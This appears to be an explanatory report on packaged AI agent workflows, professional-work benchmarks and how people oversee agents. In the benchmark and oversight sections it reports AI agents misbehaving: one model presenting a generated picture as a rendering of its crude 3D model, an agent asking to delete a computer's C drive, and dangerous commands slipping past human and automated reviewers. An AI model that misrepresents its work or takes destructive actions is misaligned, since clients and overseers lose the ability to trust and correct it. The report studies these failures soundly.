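On long desktop tasks, agents often failed because they missed a rule, lost track of a fact or stopped before the work was right. Before the agent starts, the builder of a packaged workflow tries to prevent these failures by writing down the rules, connecting the data and deciding what a finished result must contain.

Most of these products combine the same few parts. The table shows these parts for a month-end budget reconciliation, in which an accountant compares each department's spending with its budget and explains the differences.

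| Part | Purpose | In the reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of job | The company's rules for comparing spending with budgets |
| Connector | Access to data in another program | A link to the accounting system |
| Command | A short way to start a job | Typing `/month-end October` |
| Sub-agent | A second agent that handles one piece of the job | Explaining one department's overspending |
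| Schedule or trigger | A start without a person | 7 a.m. on the first working day of the month |
| Output template | A fixed form for the result | A workbook with the same sheets every month |
| Approval point | A stop until a person agrees | Before any change to the accounts |

Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes a plugin as a bundle of skills, connectors, commands and sub-agents. These parts are all files, so a company can open a plugin, change a rule in plain English and share the new version. OpenAI also uses the word "plugin", but mainly for whatever connects ChatGPT to other programs.

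### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code load skills. When a session starts, the harness gives the model only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If the model selects one for the task, it loads that skill's full instructions, and it opens the scripts and reference files only as needed.

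Loading in stages saves a lot of space. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) examined about 767,000 public skills and found that the median instruction file contains about 1,200 tokens. Loading a hundred such files at the start would take up about 120,000 tokens. But with staged loading, the model has to choose skills from their descriptions alone. For the reconciliation, "Compares monthly spending with department budgets" is a much better description than "Helps with finance".

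### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for connectors. Without a common format, developers might need a separate link for every pairing of agent and program, so five agents and twenty programs could require 100 links. With MCP, each agent needs one client and each program needs one server, for a total of 25 pieces of software.

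For the accounting system, a connector would work like this:

1. The harness connects to the accounting system's MCP server, and the user signs in.
2. The harness requests a list of tools. The server returns, for example, `get_entries`, with a description and the inputs it needs: a department, a start date and an end date.
3. The harness adds this information to the model's context.
4. The model produces a tool call for the marketing department's entries from 1 to 31 October.
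5. The harness sends the call to the server, which returns the entries as labelled records.

MCP standardises these messages, but each server's developer decides what the server can do. One accounting system may let an agent read and add entries, while another allows only reading.

A connector gives the agent access to a company's data, but not the company's rules for using it. For example, an invoice dated 30 October may enter the accounts on 2 November, and `get_entries` works with either date, so the skill has to specify which one to use.

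### A month-end reconciliation, step by step

OpenAI's accounting team has built an agent that prepares journal entries, reconciles accounts and analyses differences at the end of each month. According to OpenAI, the agent finishes in minutes and supplies the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs. A control total is a figure from an independent source that the results should match.

A simpler agent, for an invented company with 1,840 accounting entries in October, might work as follows:

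1. **Schedule.** The agent starts at 7 a.m. on 2 November and loads the reconciliation skill.
2. **Connector.** It fetches the October entries. The server returns at most 500 at a time, so this takes four calls. The amounts arrive as exact figures, but if the agent stops after three calls, it will miss 340 entries.
3. **Screen.** The company books flights through a website that has no connector. The agent opens the site in a browser, selects October and downloads a statement, which takes about 15 clicks. It could select the wrong month. Because it downloads a file instead of copying figures from the screen, it can't misread an amount.
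4. **Code.** A script from the skill adds up each department's spending and compares it with the budget. The script takes seconds and always gives the same result for the same files. It also compares the sum of all the entries with the accounting system's own total. If 340 entries are missing, the two figures differ and the script stops.
5. **Sub-agents.** Marketing has spent $46,200 against a budget of $40,000, and two other departments are also over. The main agent starts a sub-agent for each. The one for marketing searches the company's email through a connector and finds a $6,000 invoice for a trade fair in December, which the company has recorded as an October expense.
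6. **Code and template.** The agent fills in the workbook, which has sheets for totals, explanations and proposed corrections. An empty cell shows that an explanation is missing.
7. **Approval and connector.** The agent proposes to move the $6,000 out of October's expenses, which would bring marketing's spending down to $40,200. An accountant compares the proposal with the invoice and approves it, and the agent records the change through the connector.

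The sub-agents can work at the same time, and each reads only its own department's documents. The main agent receives three short explanations instead of hundreds of emails, so its context stays small. But it can't see anything a sub-agent left out.

### Connector, code or screen

Four connector calls save the agent from having to read the amounts off the screen. If it did the whole job through the screen and the accounting system displayed 40 entries per page, it would have to read 46 pages. Even with a 99.9% chance of reading each amount correctly, it would have only about a 16% chance of getting all 1,840 right.

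Code is also safer than having the model copy long lists of numbers. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found in early trials that models could choose the right calculation but altered the data when passing it to a tool. In one example, the model changed the last few digits in a table of 900 numbers, which was enough to change the recommended investments. Having scripts read the original data directly solved the problem.

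A builder should therefore have the agent use a connector where one exists, code for calculations and large batches, and the screen for everything else. But the faster methods can do more damage at once. A wrong click usually affects one form, while a script with the wrong account code can change hundreds of entries before anyone checks them.

### From Cowork to a single Claude

When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, it ran only on Macs and cost at least $100 a month. Willison notes that Anthropic opened it to $20 subscribers four days later. According to Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview*, Cowork also launched without memory, and users couldn't switch between it and ordinary chat during a conversation.

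On 30 January, Anthropic added plugins and published 11 that its own staff had built and used. Ten covered productivity, company-wide search, sales, finance, data, law, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research. The eleventh helped users create and customise plugins. At first, plugins stayed on each user's computer, which made it hard for a company to keep everyone on the same version.

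OpenAI designed its workspace agents, announced in April, for teams. A team describes a job it does often, and ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect the tools, add skills and test the result. The finished agent runs in the cloud, on a schedule or when someone asks for it in Slack, a workplace messaging program. OpenAI has since moved the agents from preview to general release for organisations.

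ChatGPT Work, launched in July, handles both one-off and recurring requests. Its scheduled tasks can start at a set time or after an event, such as the arrival of an email. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT Work cut the time its finance team spends on month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. The announcement doesn't include an error rate, so it doesn't show how accurate the work was.

Anthropic merged Cowork with chat for individual subscribers in September, as announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, and for Enterprise customers on 23 October. A conversation now begins as a chat. Anthropic says that when a task needs code or files, Claude continues in a cloud environment and returns the finished work. This is simpler for users, but they no longer have to deliberately choose to hand a task to an agent.

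By the end of 2025, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce were selling rival products called Copilot Studio, Gemini Enterprise and Agentforce. All three let a company build an agent by combining instructions, data sources and permitted actions. These companies also make much of the software that holds the data, such as Outlook, Gmail and Salesforce's customer database, whereas Claude and ChatGPT have to reach those programs through connectors or the screen.

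### A ladder of autonomy, or one coding agent?

These products can look like a progression from coding assistants to coding agents, then computer use, and finally packaged workflows that start without a request. Schedules and triggers fit this progression because they can start work when nobody is present.

The dates fit this progression less well, since Anthropic released computer use to developers in October 2024, six months before OpenAI launched Codex CLI. Packaged workflows also don't always have more freedom than coding agents. A team can require its workspace agent to ask before editing a spreadsheet, while the agents that rewrote Bun produced hundreds of thousands of lines of code under one person's supervision.

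Companies appear to have built these products by giving an existing coding agent new tools and new users. Anthropic says that its marketing and data teams had started using Claude Code instead of chat because it could handle longer tasks. It describes Cowork as "the same capability with a simplified experience". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Coworks*, Claude Code wrote all of Cowork.

OpenAI's products have a similar history. Each workspace agent uses Codex in the cloud, where it can store files and run code. In July, OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, so the coding agent and the office agent are now in the same program.

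This explanation fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than the ladder does, but it doesn't cover every company. Salesforce started selling Agentforce in 2024, before Claude Code or Codex CLI came out. The ladder also reflects a real change in how long agents work unattended.

If an office agent is largely a coding agent, it can use its programming ability for office work, for example to total the October entries. But whoever builds the workflow has to provide substitutes for a programmer's tests, such as comparing the agent's total with the accounting system's own.

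### Why a narrower job should be more reliable

A packaged workflow should make fewer mistakes than a general agent because the model has less to work out. The skill specifies details such as which date to use, and the agent doesn't have to search old reports for account codes.

A packaged workflow can also reduce the number of steps in a job. Suppose a general agent needs 300 steps, and connectors and tested scripts reduce this to 60. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, the agent's chance of completing the job rises from 5% to 55%. Control totals can catch some of the remaining errors.

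A small package also makes it easier to find the right instructions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skills, describes an experiment in which a model had to choose the right skill from a collection. It succeeded 96 to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Sorting the skills into categories reduced the problem.

None of this helps if the package leaves out the hard part of the job. Instructions on comparing budgets won't help an agent that can't tell which of two similar invoices is the right one.

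### What SkillsBench found

Li and colleagues tested whether skills help by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. *SkillsBench* has 87 tasks in eight fields, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. People chose suitable skills for each task, but the agent decided whether to use them. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task in each condition.

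The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. In finance, the pass rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%, and in office work from 40.5% to 53.0%. Agents with suitable skills still failed two-thirds of the finance tasks and almost half of the office tasks.

The benchmark probably makes skills look more useful than they would be in an ordinary office, because its reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. All the tasks also run in a terminal, so the results may not apply to work done through a graphical interface.

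Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed a needlessly complicated method, and others replaced a better method the agent would have chosen on its own.

The most comprehensive skills raised pass rates by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Length may not be the only cause, because different tasks had different skills. Still, the result is a reason not to turn a company's whole finance manual into one skill.

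Agents did worse when they had to write their own skills before starting a task. In the three combinations tested this way, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than for agents with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both let the model help write a workflow, but a person can test and correct the instructions before using them.

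### When the agent has to find the right skill

In *SkillsBench*, somebody has already picked out the relevant skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made the test gradually more realistic, using 84 of the tasks and a collection of about 34,000 public skills. These were the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
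| The right skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
| The right skills, with the choice left to the agent | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with unsuitable ones | 43.5% |
| The whole collection, including the right skills | 40.1% |
| The whole collection, without the right skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

When given the right skills, the agent loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. This fell to 31% when unsuitable skills were added. Two weaker models did slightly worse with skills from the general collection than with no skills.

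A well-made package is closest to the top two rows, because its builder has already chosen the skills. A setup in which an employee has installed dozens of plugins is closer to the third. The scores shouldn't be compared with those of Li and colleagues, because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that studies have used versions with 85, 86 and 87 tasks, and that some of the tasks they share have also changed.

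### Skills that made no difference

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 98 public skills for programming. A model wrote ten tasks for each skill, and agents attempted each task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and harness. Agents passed an average of 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them.

The researchers found that only six skills had a statistically significant effect, four helpful and two harmful. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five such results. The largest effects are probably real, because they went in the same direction in all four combinations. One skill, which led agents to use a standard library for reading settings, raised the score by 17.7 points, and another lowered it by 17.0.

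The study had only ten tasks per skill, so it could easily have missed small effects. Two of the four combinations also used small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. But the study tested the skills as a user would find them, and most did little for an agent that could already do the work.

A skill can also do harm when one of its examples conflicts with the user's request. One task required files in a folder called `ci`. Without the skill, the agent put them there and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, the agent copied a different folder name from the skill's template and failed 14. An accounting skill with last year's account code in its example could cause the same error.

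### Gains and losses in office work

*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared three sets of skills with no skills on 392 spreadsheet tasks and 94 questions about US Treasury documents, using three combinations of model and harness. In total, agents with skills solved 553 tasks that they had failed without them, but failed 324 that they had previously solved.

The agents attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 18 overall improvements were statistically significant. All three were for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where its pass rate rose from 70.2% to between 81% and 82%. Models wrote these skills after studying failures in the same benchmarks, so the gains might be smaller on new work.

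One question asked how much US spending on public works had changed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent found $549 million for 1934 and $407 million for 1946, and correctly answered $142 million. With skills, it followed their instructions to the wrong figure for 1934, $949 million, and answered $542 million, although its subtraction was correct.

Mistakes like this, where a skill led the agent to the wrong input, accounted for 59 of the 81 new failures on document questions. Only one researcher classified the causes, so the exact share is uncertain. Because arithmetic rarely causes the failure, a reconciliation skill should name the exact report and column to use.

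The same skill can also help one agent and hinder another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on the 87 tasks from *SkillsBench*. On 32 tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. A company that changes its model should therefore retest its workflows.

Cheng and colleagues also compared ways of organising several skills. Giving each stage a goal, or listing the files it needs from other stages, worked better than giving only the order in which to use the skills. In the reconciliation, such a list would show that the totals depend on the travel statement and need recalculating if the agent downloads a corrected one.

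### Documents, tools and whole workflows

A skill can contain both documents (written advice) and tools (working scripts), and Bek and colleagues tested the two separately on investment tasks. Compared with agents that had neither, agents with only the documents scored 5.6 points higher and agents with only the tools scored 19.5 points higher. Agents with both gained less than the sum of the two effects. Tools helped most with heavy calculation, and documents mattered more when the hard part was following a procedure or producing the right format.

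The researchers wrote the skills themselves for this benchmark, so a company's first attempt may not do as well. But the result supports putting the October calculations in a tested script instead of describing them to the model.

Bek and colleagues then joined nine of these stages into one workflow, in which an agent had to build an investment portfolio that followed a client's rules. The agent passed its own results from each stage to the next. The portfolios were close to the best possible by the financial measure, but none of the 33 followed all the client's rules, even though every stage passed its checks.

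The reconciliation could fail in the same way. Two sub-agents might each find the $6,000 trade-fair invoice and use it to explain a different department's overspending. Both explanations would look reasonable, and the October entries would still match the accounting system's total. To catch the mistake, the workflow would need a final check that no invoice appears in more than one correction.

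## How well agents complete professional work

Failed tests plainly show that software is unfinished, but somebody who knows the job has to decide whether a report, a floor plan or a set of accounts is good enough, and that takes time. The October reconciliation could pass every check, and the finance director could still send the workbook back because its explanations are too vague to use.

### Acceptance and the cost of checking

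Mistakes range from trivial to fatal, so counting them won't show whether a competent client would accept the work. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks that 71 professionals helped build, therefore separates critical faults, which make the work essentially unusable, from major ones, which substantially reduce its usefulness.

Whether an agent saves money also depends on what its failures cost. Suppose a client would pay a professional *H* for a job. The client tries an agent first, at a cost of *c*, and spends time worth *v* checking the result. With probability *p* the work is acceptable, and otherwise the client hires the professional after all. The expected cost is *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so trying the agent saves money only if

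*pH* > *c* + *v*.

Some rejected work needs only small corrections. If the client can fix a further share *q* of the results for *r* each, the left side becomes *pH* + *q*(*H* − *r*). The formula is optimistic because it leaves out unacceptable results that the client's check misses.

Benchmarks mostly estimate *p*. GDPval (OpenAI), the Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI) and Agents' Last Exam (led by the University of California, Berkeley) do so in quite different ways.

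| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 200, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 1,490, from 55 fields |
| Time for a person | Hours to days | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Judge | Experts who don't know which version is the AI's | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote | Scripts, with an AI judge for some visual results |
| Question | Which version is better? | Would a reasonable client accept it? | Does it match the expert's reference or checklist? |

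### GDPval

The GDPval benchmark takes its tasks from occupations that contribute heavily to gross domestic product. According to *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on another agent benchmark, a model and a professional each produce the required document or file, and experts choose the one they prefer without knowing who made which.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, described models' first results on this test as close to human level for work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration.

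In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* with an Elo rating of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1769. An Elo lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so with its 121-point lead, Opus would win about 67% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. This lead doesn't show how often either model would beat a professional.

Expert comparisons are expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

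The main objection to GDPval is that its tasks are too well-defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) make this objection in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, though they expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness. An accountant, for example, has to find out what the director wants before writing the report, but a benchmark task already includes that information.

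An expert's preference for one report over another also doesn't show that the preferred report is acceptable. The expert may choose the clearer report even though both contain an error that would embarrass the client, or may miss an error that can only be found by tracing a figure back to its source.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues bought examples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

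The agent gets the brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, as a reasonable client would, whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well. The researchers had considered detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

Evaluating 29 hours of work takes 11.4 minutes on average. A real client would probably need longer, because the evaluators have a finished professional version to compare it with and only have to reach a verdict, not find every fault or explain how to fix it.

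When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had 2.5% of its projects accepted. These were mostly cheaper jobs, together worth 1.2% of the total value. Common failures included corrupt files and videos cut short, and one agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes.

Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, so the record doesn't reliably indicate what other leading models can do.

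The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, or about four doublings, which fits that rate. The rate can't last another six months, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

Some of the rise came from more favorable test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety raised it to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, and allowed each agent up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. These changes bring the test closer to how a company would use an agent on a valuable job, but they also mean the 2025 and 2026 scores aren't strictly comparable.

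At July's success rate of 15.8%, trying Fable 5 on a $200 project would save an expected $31.60 in freelancer fees, so running the agent and checking its work would have to cost less than that in total to be worthwhile. If the agent used its full $150 budget, the project would have to be worth at least $949 to break even, not counting the cost of checking. Most projects probably use less than the full budget. At a 41.3% success rate, the expected saving on the $200 project would rise to $82.60.

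Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much clients would save across all the projects if they used an agent for each project it can complete more cheaply than a person, and a person for the rest. They leave out the cost of failed attempts, so they assume that clients know in advance which projects the agent can do.

The main objection to the index is that it covers an unusual selection of work. The researchers left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which excludes much of what office staff do. Brand and Burnham's criticism that the tasks are too self-contained also applies to the index.

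The acceptance standard may also be too strict in one respect. A client might accept a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price, but the evaluators would reject it for being worse than the freelancer's.

### Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the human judging with programs. They asked experts for projects that had taken days or weeks, then turned these into tasks on Linux and Windows machines with professional software installed. One task is to work out legal fees from a billing register, and another is to lay out a circuit board.

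Most of the scripts first test for a disqualifying fault. In a machining task, for example, the work scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest is. If the work passes this test, the script measures its quality against a reference that the agent can't see, and only full credit counts as a full pass.

In the original paper, GPT-5.5 in Codex was the best combination, fully passing 24.0% of the 152 public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest.

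Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists newer results on a revised set of 122 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. Gemini's partial score is much higher, at 77.4%, so much of its unfinished work must have been largely right. It is hard to say how much of the improvement since June is real, because the tasks changed and newer models may have seen some of the public ones in training.

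Sun and colleagues also found that in about three-quarters of its failures, Claude Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. It often improvised a script because it lacked the specialist knowledge to do the job in the intended program. A packaged workflow could supply some of that knowledge in a skill, if the workflow's builder has it.

The main objection to Agents' Last Exam is that its scoring scripts can reject a good solution that the expert didn't foresee. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found this problem in several other benchmarks. That audit didn't cover Agents' Last Exam, and a committee of experts reviews each task before release, so its error rate could be lower.

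The need for a checkable answer also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an unsuitable task, because no program could check whether the game was good. They prefer a task in which the agent reproduces an existing game, so that a script can compare the two. Much professional work is like the unsuitable task, because a business proposal or a piece of advice has no correct version to compare it with.

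### Why the scores differ so much

The same model can score two or three times as high on one of these tests as on another. The first three rows below are from June and July 2026, and the last three are from November.

| Model | Agents' Last Exam, full passes | Remote Labor Index, accepted projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 8.3% |
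| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.2% | 17.1% |

The models rank differently on Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, so the tests differ in more than difficulty. GPT-5.5 slightly outperformed Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam but had fewer than half as many projects accepted on the Remote Labor Index. It also beat Opus 4.8 on Agents' Last Exam but lost to it on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval.

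The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Only 11 of the 122 tasks in the current Agents' Last Exam are in visual media, while the Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, video and 3D modelling. Agents do best on the index's audio, image, report-writing and data-gathering jobs. They have more trouble when many files must be consistent with each other, such as views of the same house from different sides.

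Agents' scores vary just as much across types of office work. Snorkel AI also lists the top scores on narrower benchmarks: 46.0% on legal work, 25.1% on financial workflows and 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets. An average across occupations is therefore a poor guide to how well agents would do a finance department's work.

Job length seems to matter less than one might expect. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates didn't fall on jobs that take professionals longer, so METR's time-horizon method fits the data badly. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

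The choice of judge can change a score by a factor of nearly three. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators for four older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

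One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can misjudge an agent's work. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't a rendering of the model. A client who looked only at the picture might well have paid for the work, so a judge has to open the model in the right program and check its geometry to notice the problem.

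The harness also affects scores. On the spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. On OSWorld 2.0, Snorkel AI reports that Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.3% of tasks, while Steel.dev's tracker lists 32.0%. Snorkel AI ranks Claude Opus 5 first, at 44.3%.

Most of these results also count a single attempt at each task, so they don't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. *ShellBench* mentions one exception, APEX-Agents, which has 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks and reports pass^8, a measure of how often an agent succeeds on all eight attempts at a task.

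### What people use the agents for

Companies already use agents for office work, though the agents can't yet do most of it unaided. In July 2026, when Anthropic brought Cowork to phones and the web, it also published an analysis of how people used it (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*). Business processes were the largest category, and software development made up less than a tenth of sessions.

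OpenAI counts more than 1 million people who use Codex outside software development. The count includes programmers who also have Codex do other work, such as preparing a sales presentation, so these users aren't necessarily office workers.

Usage suggests that people find a product worth trying, and perhaps worth returning to, but it is poor evidence of the quality of the work. A session counts the same whether the user sends the agent's report to a client, rewrites half of it or throws it away. Some users may come back every week for a rough draft they never expected to use unchanged, and errors that nobody notices don't reduce usage.

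Customer stories have a different weakness, since the seller chooses which ones to publish. In OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT Work, a marketing executive at the software company Zapier says the agent helped her team review thousands of sales leads a month and revealed "seven figures in potential sales". She doesn't say how many of those leads became customers or how many the agent misjudged.

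### Results in firms

If agents are doing a lot of acceptable work cheaply, the savings should eventually show up in companies' accounts. That could take a while, because a company may pay for software, training and review before it saves anything.

The freelance market should show the effects sooner, since clients can switch to an agent one project at a time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. This suggests that at least some clients still pay people for substantial work involving AI. However, both companies benefit from that conclusion, and project budgets don't measure the quality of the finished work.

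A field study would give better evidence. Researchers could give an agent to a randomly chosen half of a company's teams, then compare the finished work, the hours spent on corrections and the errors that reached customers. Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers wasn't randomised, but it tracked people's actual output and found a much smaller rise in releases than in commits. Few studies of office agents have tracked actual output yet.

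Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average.

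Hong (2026) also tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI both wrote and graded the test, and it is a small research organisation whose work isn't typical of offices. But its staff know what purpose the finished work has to serve, while an outside evaluator with 20 minutes per project has to guess.

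## What people catch when they approve and review an agent's work

Even the best agents fail a large share of professional jobs, so a company that uses them needs somebody to notice the failures. That person can approve the agent's plan, approve each action, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work.

### Four forms of oversight

Suppose an employee asks an agent to submit a month's expenses from forty receipts.

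| Form of oversight | Attention it takes | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | One careful reading at the start | A wrong approach, such as reading dates month first when the shops write the day first | Anything that goes wrong later |
| Approving each action | Dozens or hundreds of small decisions | A harmful step, such as deleting the receipts folder | A step that looks normal, such as claiming 41.20 for a 14.20 receipt |
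| Watching and interrupting | Constant attention while the agent works | An agent that is stuck or has opened the wrong month | Quick actions, and anything that happens while the person looks away |
| Reviewing the result | Time that grows with the amount of work | A missing attachment or a wrong total | Errors that show only in the source documents; harm already done |

Approving each action lets a person stop a mistake before it happens. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive. But many requests are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example,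 approving `python3 setup.py` allows any code in that script to run.

A plan is easier to judge because it describes in plain language what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval methods and finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information. Most approval prompts in current products show only one line of raw command.

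Watching an agent is tiring, and the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little of it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative features such as hidden terms. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which were shown side by side, and often missing actions. People said they had not noticed a manipulative feature 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when doing the task themselves. Supervision still improved the results, mainly because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

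Reviewing the result lets the person choose when to pay attention. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people can only correct behaviour they can find.

Most people combine these methods. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of software practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents during a task, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

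### Approval fatigue

In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true share who read prompts carefully may be lower. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

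People who see the same kind of request again and again stop examining it, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of the permission prompts. This suggests that people think harder about plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Prompts can still lead to more corrections in total when there are many more of them. A session with one plan and 50 prompts would average 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected prompts, but the user has to answer about 33 prompts for each one they reject.

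To measure how well people spot danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each tester's session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers stopped so few commands, because most testers missed the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work.

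The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have taken less care because they had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use an automated reviewer by default instead of asking the user to approve actions, and in October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Automated reviewers caught far more than people did in the company's test, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites independent testing that found further misses.

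Willison (2026) responded to Anthropic's announcement a day later in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and preferred to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of an agent's reach.

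### Do experienced users supervise less?

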